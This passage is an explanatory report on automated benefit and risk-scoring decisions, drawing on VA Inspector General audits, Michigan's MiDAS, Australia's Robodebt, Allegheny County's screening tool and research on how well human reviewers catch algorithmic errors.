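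If staff check 2 percent of claims at random, Rosa's has a 98 percent chance of not being checked. But the same fault will have affected every other claimant with a death certificate and no marriage record. If the checkers find it in one of those claims, they can ask for a list of all the others, including Rosa's. Random checks work better on software than on people in this respect, because an employee who occasionally overlooks a document doesn't leave a pattern to search for.

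The checkers need the right question on their checklist, which VA's quality reviewers lacked when staff failed to flag removed fiduciaries. They also need the authority to get the rule changed. If they can only correct the files they happen to open, the software will keep making the same mistake. Even when the checks work, they come too late to prevent the first payments, so the administrator still has to decide whether to ask Rosa for the money back. (How many claims to check is a separate question.)

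### A person appears only on appeal

The software grants or refuses the claim and sends the notice. A person reads the file only if the claimant objects in time. The state Medicaid system that automatically denies incomplete requests is a partial example, since the doctor can resubmit without an appeal.

This design would not catch the problem in Rosa's claim, because the faulty rule leads the software to grant her the pension and she has no reason to appeal a decision in her favor. Daniel's first wife might object if she learns of the award and has a right to challenge it.

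If the administrator corrects the rule, the software detects the missing record and refuses Rosa's claim, which leaves her to resolve the problem. A notice that explains which other evidence the administrator accepts, such as a statement from a wedding guest, gives her a reasonable chance of resolving it. If the notice reads only "relationship not established", she may think the administrator has decided she wasn't really married, and give up. The administrator will then never learn whether it wrongly refused her.

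Even if Rosa is granted an appeal, nobody may read her documents. States told MACPAC that they use generative AI to summarize clinical reviewers' notes when responding to appeals. If a pension administrator did something similar, the official hearing Rosa's appeal should still read her sister's letter about the wedding, because a summary might reduce it to "no marriage certificate provided".

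## What happened when systems decided on their own?

In its April 2026 review, the VA Office of Inspector General checked survivors' claims like Rosa's that software had granted without anyone opening the file. The inspectors found that the system usually paid people who were entitled to the money, but almost never explained its decisions properly. Systems in Michigan and Australia that demanded money from people did far more damage.

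### How VA's system grants a claim

VA's system checks data from the survivor's application, the death certificate and other documents against its rules. For each claim it grants, it produces a decision, an award that sets the payment, and a letter to the survivor. Employees in Philadelphia receive any claim the system can't grant.

VA has made some grants this way for over a decade. In its formal reply to the inspectors, it dated its first end-to-end grants to 2014. Those claims depended mainly on whether the veteran had a total disability rating, which software can read off a record. In November 2019 VA began automating a harder kind of claim, in which someone has to link the veteran's death to a service-connected condition. (Staff told the inspectors that this began in May 2020.)

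To make that link, the system compares the cause of death on the certificate with the disabilities in the veteran's record. This step went wrong for the $22,692 payment that the system approved within two days. The veteran had service-connected hypertension (high blood pressure), but the death certificate listed pulmonary hypertension (high pressure in the arteries of the lungs).

The two conditions can be related, so the survivor might have had a good claim. But *A VA system paid out millions in ‘improper’ claims* (Nieberg, 2026) quotes the inspectors' explanation that VA needed a medical opinion to connect them. A tired employee could also have confused the two conditions. The next employee might have noticed the difference, but software would presumably make the same match whenever the same two entries appeared.

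### What the inspectors checked

The inspectors began with 8,488 automated grants made between September 2023 and August 2024. They excluded grants based on a total disability rating or on harm from VA medical treatment, and estimated that 8,119 were within the scope of their review.

Early tests suggested that the system made more mistakes when hypertension caused or contributed to the death. The inspectors therefore split the grants into 1,003 hypertension cases and 7,485 other cases, and drew 80 files from each group. Because the groups differ in size, each hypertension file represents about 12 grants in the final estimates, and each of the other files about 89.

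| Defect | Files in the sample of 160 | Estimate for all 8,119 grants | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The decision did not list the evidence as the law requires | 160 | 8,119 | 7,969 |
| The explanation was shorter than VA's manual required | 159 | 8,107 | 7,881 |
| The notice omitted findings in the survivor's favor | 145 | 7,166 | 7,020 |
| An internal summary sheet was in the wrong order | 134 | 6,493 | 5,654 |
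| VA made an improper payment | 9 | 418 | 189 |

The improper payments fell into four types. The system granted benefits for a condition unrelated to service, failed to verify that the claimant was eligible, set the wrong start date, or left out the extra payment for a surviving spouse who needs a caregiver. Some survivors therefore received too much and others too little.

### Why the review reports minimums

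The estimate of 418 improper payments rests on only nine files. Judging by the weights, five were hypertension cases and four were not, since no other split produces 418. If the inspectors had drawn one more bad file from the larger group, the estimate would have been above 500, and with one fewer it would have been below 330.

The estimate of 418 has a 90 percent confidence interval of 124 to 713. The inspectors considered the estimate too unstable for the main text, so they reported a minimum of 189, rounded to 190. If they repeated the review many times with new samples, a minimum calculated this way would fall below the true number about 90 percent of the time. The minimum is higher than 124 because it allows a 10 percent chance of error at the bottom and sets no upper limit, while the interval allows a 5 percent chance of error at each end.

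A minimum makes sense in an audit because the agency can't easily argue that the real number is lower, but it is a poor guide to how often the system gets a payment wrong. A reader could take "at least 2 percent" to mean about 2 percent, when the best estimate is about 5 percent and the interval reaches almost 9 percent. The inspectors also reported at least $2.7 million in improper payments, but their best estimate was $6.7 million, with an interval from $1.6 million to $11.8 million. On the best estimate, a reviewer would find one improper payment in about every 19 files, compared with one in every 43 at the reported minimum.

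VA objected that the review didn't explain how the inspectors had determined that hypertension claims were "more prone to error". The inspectors replied that they hadn't concluded that. Their sample wouldn't have supported it anyway, because five bad files out of 80 is hardly different from four out of 80.

### A correct payment with a defective notice

The evidence in the file supported most of the grants, and most of these survivors were entitled to their money, but VA explained the decisions badly. Some public accounts have obscured this. WFDD's headline, *Audit finds VA automation glitch ruined 98% of veteran survivors' benefits claims*, suggests that almost everyone lost out. Lostritto (2026), in *VA Computer System Paid Out Millions in Improper DIC Benefits*, writes that the system approved thousands of claims incorrectly.

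Some of the defects hardly matter, such as the order of entries on an internal sheet, which is unlikely to affect a survivor. The missing long explanations are weak evidence against automation, because VA staff told the inspectors that employees often wrote short ones too. VA dropped the requirement for long explanations for both kinds of claim in March 2025, after the inspectors shared their findings.

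The incomplete lists of evidence are more serious. Most decisions listed only the death certificate, even though the system may have used other documents, such as proof that the claimant was the veteran's spouse. The letters also contained vague entries such as "The application", with no form number or date of receipt. The date of receipt can affect when payments start, so a widow who doesn't have it may not notice if VA started hers too late. A complete list would also show someone in Rosa's position that the administrator had no marriage record.

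Omitting favorable findings from VA's automated letters could hurt survivors later. A favorable finding is a conclusion on a point that supports the claim, such as that the veteran's service qualifies, that his death was service-connected, or that the claimant is an eligible dependent. The letters had a section called "Findings of Facts", but it typically referred the survivor to a generic attachment about the legal criteria.

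Six years after a grant, a VA employee might doubt that military service caused the veteran's heart disease. An earlier finding that it did would bind the employee unless he could show a clear and unmistakable error. If the veteran's widow has a letter stating that finding, she can show it to her lawyer. Otherwise, she may try to prove the whole medical case again, perhaps after the doctors who treated her husband have retired.

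VA replied that the automated decisions "comply with all legal requirements". It argued that the law sets no minimum number of favorable findings and doesn't require VA to put them in the decision rather than the letter. VA may be right about where the findings can go, but it still has to give them to survivors, and the inspectors found that in most cases it had not. Staff at the Pension and Fiduciary Service had agreed with the inspectors on this point in May 2025, ten months before VA sent its formal reply.

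### The defect VA closed in April 2020

VA had known about the evidence lists for years. In April 2020 one of its analysts reported in the agency's defect tracking system that the automated decisions listed only the death certificate as evidence. The Pension and Fiduciary Service closed the report the same month without changing anything.

The inspectors concluded from the tracking system that the service saw no legal problem because the decision would list the death certificate and the letter would list the application, so a survivor who read both would see the two main documents. That reasoning isn't absurd, but it leaves out all the other evidence the system used. VA's manual also required details such as the date VA received each item. All 160 decisions in the inspectors' sample, made three to four years later, still had incomplete lists.

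The analyst noticed a pattern, described it accurately and reported it through the proper channel, as one would hope from a person overseeing automated decisions. But the Pension and Fiduciary Service, which judged the complaint, had created the automation rules itself. An analyst outside the service could not make it change them.

### Why VA's quality reviews missed the problem

The Pension and Fiduciary Service reviews its automation in three ways. It checks decisions after a system update, runs targeted reviews when it sees a trend, and has a separate quality program for automated decisions. In the year the inspectors examined, neither the update checks nor the targeted reviews led to any recommendations for improving the automation.

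The quality program's checklist covered whether the system had extracted the data correctly, followed its rules and made the right decision to grant benefits. Unlike the checklist for employees' decisions, it did not cover favorable findings, the list of evidence or the explanation. A careful reviewer could therefore follow it and still pass a letter that left out information the law requires.

VA agreed to revise the automation checklist but said it would never be identical to the manual one because manual checklists look for "human variance that does not exist in the requirements-based automation environment".

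This argument has some merit. If software uses the same template for everyone, a few letters may be enough to show what the template leaves out. But if the checklist never mentioned the missing findings, even reading 10,000 letters wouldn't reveal them.

The audit also casts doubt on how uniform the automated decisions were. Favorable findings were missing from 145 of the 160 letters, so the other 15 must have differed. Nine of the 160 grants led to improper payments. Survivors' circumstances vary, so the same rule can work well for a simple death certificate and badly for one with an unusual diagnosis.

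The VA Office of Inspector General's *Delays in Pension Automation Updates* examined 150 burial claims that VA's automated system had completed between January 2023 and March 2024. The inspectors estimated that 83 percent of all burial claims the system completed in that period contained an error. The system handled 90 percent of burial allowances and 95 percent of plot allowances correctly. Most errors involved the cost of transporting the veteran's remains, which the system processed wrongly in an estimated 79 percent of claims.

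The system had no rules to make sure it handled transportation reimbursement properly, and VA's own policy was inconsistent. The system sometimes refused to reimburse a family when it should have sent the claim to an employee. Some other families never got their money, and some received a letter with no decision on transportation. A reviewer who checked only whether the system had followed its rules might have passed many of these claims, because the rules needed to catch the errors were missing.

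The April 2026 review included no sample of survivors' claims decided by hand, so it doesn't show whether employees would have made fewer improper payments. The VA Office of Inspector General found errors in about a third of manual benefit reductions, but reducing benefits is different work from deciding survivors' claims.

### Did VA's plan comply with the PACT Act?

The PACT Act required VA to explain to Congress how it would incorporate the principle that automation "should not be end-to-end". VA sent its plan in March 2023 and a supplement in December 2024. According to the inspectors, neither disclosed that VA was already granting some survivors' claims with no human involvement.

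VA's lawyers had already advised on August 3, 2022, a week before the Act became law, that the principles were aspirational because Congress had written "should" and "should not". In their view, the Act only required VA to describe how it intended to use the principles and did not prevent VA from paying certain survivors automatically.

The lawyers' reading reasonably defends the automated grants, but it doesn't explain why the plan left them out. If VA's only duty was to describe how it would incorporate the principles, it should have described the program that most obviously departed from them. VA could have told Congress that a quick automatic grant helps a grieving family and that employees still handle every claim that might be refused. Congress could then have decided whether to accept the exception.

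Other public statements from VA have added to the confusion. In GovCIO Media's *VA Modernization Effort Dramatically Cuts Benefits Claims Backlog*, a VA official named Orifici emphasized that people, not AI or automated systems, decide all claims. He may have meant only disability claims, but the statement would be wrong if applied to every VA benefit.

VA consulted its lawyers again at the inspectors' request, and the inspectors closed this recommendation on July 8, 2026. Their closure notice doesn't include the lawyers' conclusion. The omission from the plan is clear, but there is still no public answer on whether it broke the law.

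### Have the fixes arrived?

VA has made some of the promised changes. On July 8, the VA Office of Inspector General closed its recommendation on the quality checklist, about ten weeks after VA's target date. But as of its last public update in late August 2026, the office still listed the most important recommendation as open, which is that VA make the automated decisions and notices comply with the law and VA's own manual.

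VA's target date for this work is October 31, 2026, which had not passed as of early October. It planned to move the claims to a new platform, Smart Pension Automation, in April and then add the improvements. In May, a VA spokesperson told Nieberg that the agency was "on track" to carry out the recommendations later in the year. The inspectors had also reviewed 20 more automated decisions from September and October 2025 and found similar errors.

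The improvements VA described in its reply mostly concern paperwork: the explanation, the internal summary sheet, the dates VA received evidence, and the favorable findings. VA said its new requirements address the inspectors' concerns, but it didn't specifically mention mismatched medical conditions, unverified claimants or wrong start dates. Payments to survivors could therefore still be wrong even if the letters about them are much better.

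The delay matters more because VA is expanding its use of automation. In May 2025, it announced that staff were using improved automation to process more than 1,000 payments or adjustments a day for this benefit. Pending claims then fell sharply, GovCIO Media reported. If the faulty rules remain in place, they will affect more survivors.

When VA corrects a mistaken award, a widow could lose a monthly payment she has relied on for three years. Claire Hillan Sosa, a disability attorney, told WFDD that VA may propose to end the benefits of survivors it paid by mistake, who then have a limited time to request a hearing. She thinks VA is unlikely to demand past payments back, because it usually absorbs the cost of its own administrative mistakes.

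### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. One of its tasks was to find people who had hidden earnings while claiming unemployment benefits. It compared the earnings claimants reported each week with employers' quarterly wage records, and could do this by spreading the quarter's wages evenly over 13 weeks.

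This rule fails for anyone who starts or stops work during the quarter, as people on unemployment benefits often do. Suppose a woman earns $6,500 in the first five weeks, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other eight. Spread over the quarter, her wages come to $500 a week. She truthfully reported no earnings during those eight weeks, but the system would treat her as having hidden $500 in each of them.

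MiDAS then sent claimants a questionnaire about the discrepancy, often to online accounts they no longer checked because their claims had ended. If someone didn't reply in time, the system could find fraud by default. Fraud requires intent, and an unanswered message is very weak evidence of intent. The agency could demand repayment of the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and collect the money from tax refunds and wages.

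For many cases, the agency had substituted a deadline for review by an employee, who would have looked at the pay records and asked whether the claimant had meant to deceive the agency.

The Contrarian's *The Algorithm Said No*, an opinion article, gives the error rate that people usually quote, 93 percent. That figure comes from the agency's early review of about 22,000 fraud findings that the computer had made alone. The agency's fuller review covered October 2013 to August 2015 and separated those findings from ones in which staff took part:

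| Who made the fraud finding | Findings | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85 percent |
| The computer with some staff involvement | 22,589 | 44 percent |

The agency had therefore wrongly accused people of fraud about 44,000 times. (Some of them may still have received too much money through an honest mistake.)

The error rate was about half as high when staff were involved, which suggests that people helped. But the agency didn't assign cases to staff at random, so staff may have handled cases in which fraud was easier to prove. Even with staff involved, almost half of the agency's findings were wrong, and "some involvement" could mean much less than a new investigation. An employee who starts from the computer's wage figures and an unanswered questionnaire can easily arrive at the same finding the computer produced.

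Staff can also introduce mistakes. VA staff, for example, made nearly 10,000 unwarranted or poorly justified overrides of disability software in six months of 2024, according to FedScoop's *VA OIG*.

Michigan stopped making fraud findings by computer alone in 2015, after claimants had begun to sue. It later refunded about $21 million. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that claimants could seek damages from the state for due process violations. The state agreed that year to pay $20 million to settle their case, more than seven years after the agency first took money from some of them.

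### Australia's Robodebt

Australia made a similar mistake by averaging income over a longer period. Its benefits agency, Centrelink, based payments on people's income in each fortnight, but the tax office recorded their annual income. Under the scheme that became known as Robodebt, Centrelink divided a person's annual income by 26 and treated the result as their income for each fortnight.

A man who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight. If he had claimed benefits in the second half and correctly reported no income, Centrelink would calculate that it had overpaid him. The average was sure to be accurate only for people with a steady income all year, and they were less likely to need benefits for part of it.

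Centrelink had compared tax records with benefit claims for years, but its staff usually investigated a mismatch before raising a debt, and could ask the employer for pay records. Under Robodebt, recipients had to explain the mismatch themselves, sometimes with payslips from several years earlier. If they couldn't find the payslips or didn't reply, the system could calculate a debt from their average income. At its peak, the scheme started about 20,000 reviews a week, compared with the roughly 20,000 cases a year that staff had handled before.

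Employees didn't always prevent the error. In the scheme's first year, before the online system was ready, staff applied averages by hand. A bad rule is still invalid when a person applies it, though a person may have more chance to notice that it produces strange results.

There is no error rate for Robodebt comparable to Michigan's 85 percent. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court of Australia that it could not lawfully base a debt on averaged income alone. This undermined every debt calculated that way, even if some of those people had been overpaid. In 2021 the court put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, raised against roughly 433,000 people, of which the government had collected about A$751 million.

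The government announced refunds in 2020 and agreed to pay another A$112 million to settle a class action. In its 2023 report, a royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

### Who noticed, and what they could change

The three agencies' worst errors came from software that followed its rules correctly. In each case, the agency chose a shortcut that worked for some people, such as matching the names of two conditions or averaging a worker's wages, and the system also applied it to people for whom it was wrong. Correcting one person's case did not change the rule for everyone else.

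Lawyers at Australia's social services department warned in 2014 that averaging would probably be unlawful without new legislation. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of an appeals tribunal, began overturning debts based on it. The government didn't appeal to the tribunal's higher level, which might have issued a public ruling that affected other cases. Carney's decisions helped the individual recipients, but Centrelink kept averaging for more than two years. VA's analyst had a similar experience in 2020, except that nobody corrected even the individual letters.

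The systems differed most in what they did when evidence was missing. VA's survivors' system was supposed to send doubtful claims to an employee, so most of its harm came from doubtful claims that it failed to flag. Michigan and Australia treated a claimant's failure to respond as a reason to take money. That choice did more damage than the lack of sophisticated software, and an agency using paper forms could make the same choice.

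The systems also differed in who paid for their mistakes. When VA overpaid a survivor, taxpayers lost money first, and the survivor had little reason to complain, so the inspectors could find the error only by opening files. In Michigan and Australia, people with low incomes had to pay immediately, and many complained. But fighting a debt takes time, records and often a lawyer, so some people paid money they didn't owe.

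Complaints are therefore an unreliable way to find a faulty rule, even one that hurts people. The Contrarian describes an older case in Indiana, where an automated system cut off benefits to a cancer patient, Omega Young, after she missed an appointment because she was in the hospital. She appealed and won, but the decision came the day after she died. Some families in VA's burial program had even less chance to object, because VA didn't tell them in its letters that it had made a decision about transportation costs.

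## Do reviewers catch the machine's errors?

Michigan's fraud findings were wrong about half as often when staff were involved, but almost 10,000 of the findings involving staff were still false. A reviewer can fail by accepting a wrong result or by changing a right one. Her detection rate is the share of wrong results she corrects, and her false override rate is the share of right results she changes to wrong ones.

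Suppose software decides 1,000 claims and gets 50 of them wrong. A reviewer who catches 60 percent of the errors corrects 30. If she also wrongly changes 4 percent of the 950 correct decisions, she adds 38 errors, and the agency ends up with 58 wrong decisions instead of 50. But if the software were worse and got 200 claims wrong, the same reviewer would correct 120, add 32 errors, and reduce the total to 112.

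In general, review reduces the number of errors only if d × e is greater than f × (1 − e), where e is the software's error rate, d is the detection rate and f is the false override rate. With software that is right 95 percent of the time, a false override rate of just over 3 percent cancels out all the good done by this reviewer. (The formula counts every error equally. An agency might reasonably accept a few more wrongful grants to prevent one wrongful refusal.)

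### Green's case against human oversight

Lawmakers who require a human reviewer usually assume that she will catch the machine's errors. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, collected 41 policy documents from around the world and compared their assumptions about human oversight with research on how people perform it. The documents include 23 proposed or enacted laws, eight pieces of guidance, and ten documents about American risk tools used in criminal justice and child welfare.

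Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made "solely" by software, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Green objects that an agency can escape such a rule by adding an official's signature. Another 14 stress that officials keep the discretion to depart from the software's advice. Green cites evidence that officials use this discretion badly, both when they accept the software's output and when they reject it. Police in London accepted wrong output, judging facial recognition matches to be correct at three times the true rate. American judges often rejected a tool's advice to release a defendant, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

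The remaining seven documents require "meaningful" human involvement, which generally means that the reviewer has the authority to disagree, understands the system, and weighs all the evidence. Green replies that officials in most high-stakes settings already have that authority, and it hasn't helped much. Explanations can make people trust a recommendation more even when it is wrong, and in one experiment, seeing how a model worked made people worse at spotting its mistakes. Automation bias also persists after training and explicit instructions to check the system.

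He thinks the task itself is part of the problem. An agency buys software because it predicts better than the staff, and then asks the same staff to check its predictions. Courts have contradicted themselves in a similar way. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld a sentence for which the judge had seen a risk score, on the grounds that he would have imposed the same sentence without it. That reasoning leaves the score with no purpose, since it may never change a sentence.

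Green also worries that human oversight makes bad software look safe and shifts blame to junior staff. When Detroit police wrongly arrested a man after a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed the investigators, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green wants agencies to prove that their form of oversight works before they use the software.

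### Does the evidence support him?

Green is right that many policies assume reviewers have a skill that nobody has tested. His broader conclusion, that people mostly can't oversee algorithms, is open to several objections.

An override isn't necessarily a mistake. A judge who detains a low-risk defendant may have heard about a threat to a witness, and Green points out that risk assessment tools leave out factors judges must consider. A rise in detention therefore doesn't prove that judges are making more errors. Treating Black and white defendants differently when they have the same score is much harder to defend.

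His evidence also comes largely from predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Nobody can check such a prediction when the decision is made. Much of benefits administration concerns facts that someone can look up, such as whether a marriage record exists.

A reviewer who is less accurate than the software overall can still catch its errors if she has information it lacks. For example, a clerk who is much worse at arithmetic than a pension program can still notice that it has used another member's salary.

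Green acknowledges that the limits of what better design could achieve are an open empirical question, and he cites experiments in which people did better when they made a preliminary decision before seeing the software's suggestion. He also notes that staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their tool's errors, but he gives that case less attention than it deserves.

### A faulty risk score in Allegheny County

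Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. Call workers decide which reports to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses public records on the family to produce a risk score from 1 to 20. If the score for a child's risk of being removed from home is 18 or more, the tool labels the investigation "mandatory", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to skip it.

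For a time, a technical fault made certain database queries return zero, so some scores were wrong and the tool could treat a family with a long history as having none. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores to see what workers had done when shown incorrect ones. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

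The workers did pay attention to the tool. They investigated about 45 percent of reports both before and after they began using it, but they chose different ones. Among families whose correct score was in the mandatory range, the share investigated rose from 58 to 71 percent.

Workers also seem to have noticed when the tool underestimated the risk. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher, but only about 30 percent of the others. For families whose correct score was in the mandatory range, workers were about as likely to investigate when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low as when it was right.

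Those extra investigations were usually worthwhile. In the same 11 to 15 range, more than half of the investigated families with underestimated scores later received services, compared with 15 percent of the other families. A social worker who had visited the home decided whether the family would receive them.

The workers did less well when the tool overstated the risk. They still investigated 57 percent of the reports that it wrongly labeled mandatory, compared with 66 percent of all reports with that label. Some of the wrongly labeled families may have needed a visit anyway, since the score is only one consideration. Needing a supervisor's approval may also have discouraged workers from dropping a case. Below the highest scores, there was no clear sign that they corrected overestimates.

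This gives a benefits agency more reassurance about claims that software wrongly approves than about claimants it wrongly flags for fraud.

### What the call workers could see

The workers could use what they heard on the call, which the tool could not. A neighbor might describe a child left alone overnight, which no database would contain. Workers could also check the county's records for the family history that the tool had counted as zero. Those who had worked there before August 2016 had experience reading the records without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well.

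The tool gave no explanation for its scores. If it had displayed "previous reports: 0", a worker might have spotted the fault at once. But she might also have believed the zero and seen no need to open the records.

The study can't show which of these factors mattered, because the researchers couldn't vary what the workers saw. Most of the scoring errors were small, and the researchers judged the workers mainly against the score the tool should have shown, which is only an estimate of the danger to a child. Still, the workers were trained staff deciding real cases, and they didn't accept the tool's scores automatically.

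### VA's 50,800 overrides

The software that VA staff use to decide disability claims calculates some results and issues warnings, and staff can override either if they give a reason. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of VBA's Process for System Overrides* (2026) estimated that staff made about 50,800 overrides from April through September 2024. The inspectors checked a sample of 244.

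| What the software does | Estimated overrides | Files checked | Override was wrong | Override was right but badly justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns against an unnecessary repeat medical exam | 664 | 137 | 73% | 2% |
| Warns against rating the same symptom twice | 25,949 | 61 | 18% | 18% |
| Warns that a veteran may qualify for an extra "housebound" payment | 11,371 | 10 | 0% | 0% |
| Calculates how severe a disability is | 12,608 | 24 | 0% | 0% |
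| Calculates when payments should start | 162 | 12 | 0% | 0% |

The first two categories account for about 26,600 overrides, and the inspectors faulted 37 percent of them, or 9,900. In about 5,200 of these cases, the employee should not have overridden the software. In the other 4,700, the override was right, but the employee didn't properly explain it.

On these estimates, about 10 percent of all the overrides were wrong, and employees were right to override the software more than 45,000 times in six months. Green argues that if a system needs this many overrides, the agency should repair it. Some of VA's warnings are only prompts to check something, so a justified override doesn't always mean the software made a mistake. But VA can still learn a lot from the justified overrides about where the software doesn't fit the evidence.

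The audit gives neither a detection rate nor a false override rate. The inspectors looked only at overrides, so they did not find the wrong results that employees accepted, which they would have needed to calculate a detection rate. An employee who accepted every result would not appear in the audit.

The perfect results in the last three categories are also less certain than they look, because they rest on only 46 files. The inspectors checked only ten housebound overrides, and even if all ten are right, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 26 percent.

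In fiscal 2025, VA's own staff reviewed overrides, mostly of the severity calculator, and found only about 64 percent accurate, whereas the inspectors had found all 24 of theirs correct. If 64 percent were the true rate among the files the inspectors drew from, the chance of their result would be less than 1 in 40,000. The two teams must have chosen different kinds of files or applied different standards. For repeat exams, VA's staff found more of the overrides accurate than the inspectors did, 56 percent compared with about 25 percent.

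### Why some overrides went wrong

A difference between the tasks probably explains much of the pattern. An employee who overrides a calculator usually has evidence that its answer doesn't fit. The inspectors had also reported faults in the start-date calculator in 2025, so rejecting its answer was often sensible.

The warnings about exams and double ratings remind the employee that a regulation limits what she is about to do. To override one correctly, she needs to understand the regulation better than the people who programmed the warning. VA can't use one symptom to support two ratings, for example, but an employee gave a veteran 30 percent for flat feet and 10 percent for plantar fasciitis, another foot condition, and counted the same foot pain toward both. VA overpaid about $3,700.

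In another case, a veteran should have been rated 100 percent for six months and 10 percent after that under the rules. The employee overrode the warning, scheduled an exam the rules didn't call for, and continued the 100 percent rating. This cost VA about $16,000 in overpayments and $490 for the exam.

Employees picked a reason from a list for both kinds of warning, so the way they recorded their reasons doesn't explain why they were usually wrong on the exam warnings while the inspectors found no errors on the housebound warnings.

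Only 12 of the 96 wrong overrides in the sample had led to avoidable spending, about $67,200 in total, though most of the others could still affect later payments or exams. The $67,200 covers only the files the inspectors opened, not all 50,800 overrides. An unnecessary exam can also cost a veteran a day's pay or make him relive a traumatic event.

### The reviews that VA stopped

In January 2018, VA told the quality teams at its regional offices to decide whether each override was warranted, give the employee feedback, and follow up on corrections. It removed the procedures for these checks in February 2019 and the duty to do them in July 2020.

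VA stopped because its lists of overrides were hard to use and included many that employees had reversed before finishing the claim. Most of the remaining overrides were correct.

But an average can hide a serious problem in a small category. Exam overrides made up only about 1 percent of the total in 2024, so even though three-quarters of them had something wrong, they barely affected the overall error rate. VA could have dropped the checks on start dates and kept them for exams.

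Without the reviews, employees had no good way to learn that they were misreading a rule. Some told the VA Office of Inspector General that they assumed their overrides were accurate because nobody had said otherwise. VA had never published guidance on what counts as an adequate reason for an override. One regional office had more than 15,000 overrides waiting for review, and staff had to search the system one page at a time.

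VA also lost a source of information about its software. If hundreds of employees reject the same calculation for the same reason, the rule behind it probably needs changing, but someone has to read the reasons to notice the pattern.

VA agreed to all five of the inspectors' recommendations. It aims to publish guidance on justifications by July 31, 2026, and to bring back individual reviews by the end of the year.

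### The blood pressure summaries

An older VA project shows how a reviewer can accept wrong output even with the full file available. In December 2021, VA began using software to help with claims from veterans whose high blood pressure had worsened. The tool searched medical records for blood pressure readings and medications and put them on a summary sheet. An employee then decided the claim. A note on the sheet warned that the tool didn't check every source and that the employee had to.

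The VA Office of Inspector General's *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023) examined 60 of the first 183 claims. Employees had decided 16 of them (27 percent) wrongly, and 28 of the summary sheets were deficient. One sheet listed a reading from 1902 for a veteran born in 1959 and presented oxygen levels as blood pressure.

In one case, a veteran had three readings from the same day. The sheet showed two, one of which was high enough for a larger benefit. The employee granted the increase, apparently without finding the third reading in the records. Only one of the three readings supported the increase, so the veteran didn't qualify. Employees told the inspectors that there was a risk of relying on the sheet alone, despite the warning.

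The inspectors blamed most of the wrong decisions on unclear guidance, although the pattern looks like automation bias. A manager had told staff by email that a single reading could be enough, while VA's manual called for three in a medical exam for these claims. VA later reviewed 35 automated claims decided on one reading and found that 27 needed correcting. Employees could have made those mistakes even if they had read every page carefully.

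VA's quality staff, who checked the tool's work, did worse at catching errors than the people using it. They reviewed the summary sheets and reported that they were 100 percent accurate, including ones that the inspectors had found deficient. A contractor then checked 37 sheets and found errors in every one. A VA manager suggested that the quality staff were wrong for the job because they had no expertise in automation.

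The contrast with Allegheny County may be due to what the software produced. A risk score doesn't show what happened in a family, so a call worker still has a reason to check the evidence. But a list of blood pressure readings appears to be the evidence itself, so an employee who reads it may feel that she has already checked.

### What controlled experiments have found

Audits and accidents can't show what the same person would have done with different advice, so researchers have also run experiments.

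In the Netherlands, researchers gave 605 people a prediction of teachers' performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some participants thought the prediction came from an algorithm, and others thought it came from a human expert. Those who thought it came from an algorithm were no more likely to follow it than the others. A second experiment, with 904 people, had the same result.

The researchers took this as evidence against automation bias, but it shows only that participants didn't favor the algorithm. They could have followed bad advice from both sources equally often.

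The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance, whether from the algorithm or the expert, when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This pattern, called selective adherence, can worsen both rates at once, because a reviewer would correct fewer of the mistakes that hurt minority claimants and more readily override accurate advice that favors them.

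A third experiment, with 1,345 Dutch civil servants, found no selective adherence. It took place soon after the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax authority had falsely accused thousands of parents, many from immigrant families, of fraud. The researchers suggested that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the effect could fade over time. Officials may also behave better in a survey about a fictional teacher than when handling real files at the end of a long day.

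In the broadest summary of the earlier research, published in 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23 standard deviations. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks.

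The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The AI's advice tended to help when people were better, but adding people tended to make the results worse when the AI was better, as happens when a reviewer spoils more correct decisions than she fixes wrong ones. The experiments dated from 2020 to mid-2023, so they mostly tested older systems. Few involved anything like a benefits office, where a reviewer may have documents that the software never processed.

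Newer work has moved toward professionals and real cases. In a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on whether oversight prevents discrimination, about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a discriminatory AI or one designed to be fair. They were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Their own prejudices also affected their decisions when the AI was fair.

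A caseworker who reviews one file at a time is unlikely to catch a biased model. A loan officer who sees the AI reject one woman can't tell whether it would have accepted a man with the same finances. She would need to compare many cases to find out whether the model treats women differently.

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, gave a judge a risk score in some of about 1,900 real criminal cases, chosen more or less at random. In an analysis published in 2025, Kosuke Imai and his colleagues found that the score did not significantly improve the judge's decisions about when to require cash bail, but that the judge did better than the score would have done alone. An official who largely ignores a weak tool may be using good judgment, and a count of overrides wouldn't show that.

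### Which cases favor the reviewer?

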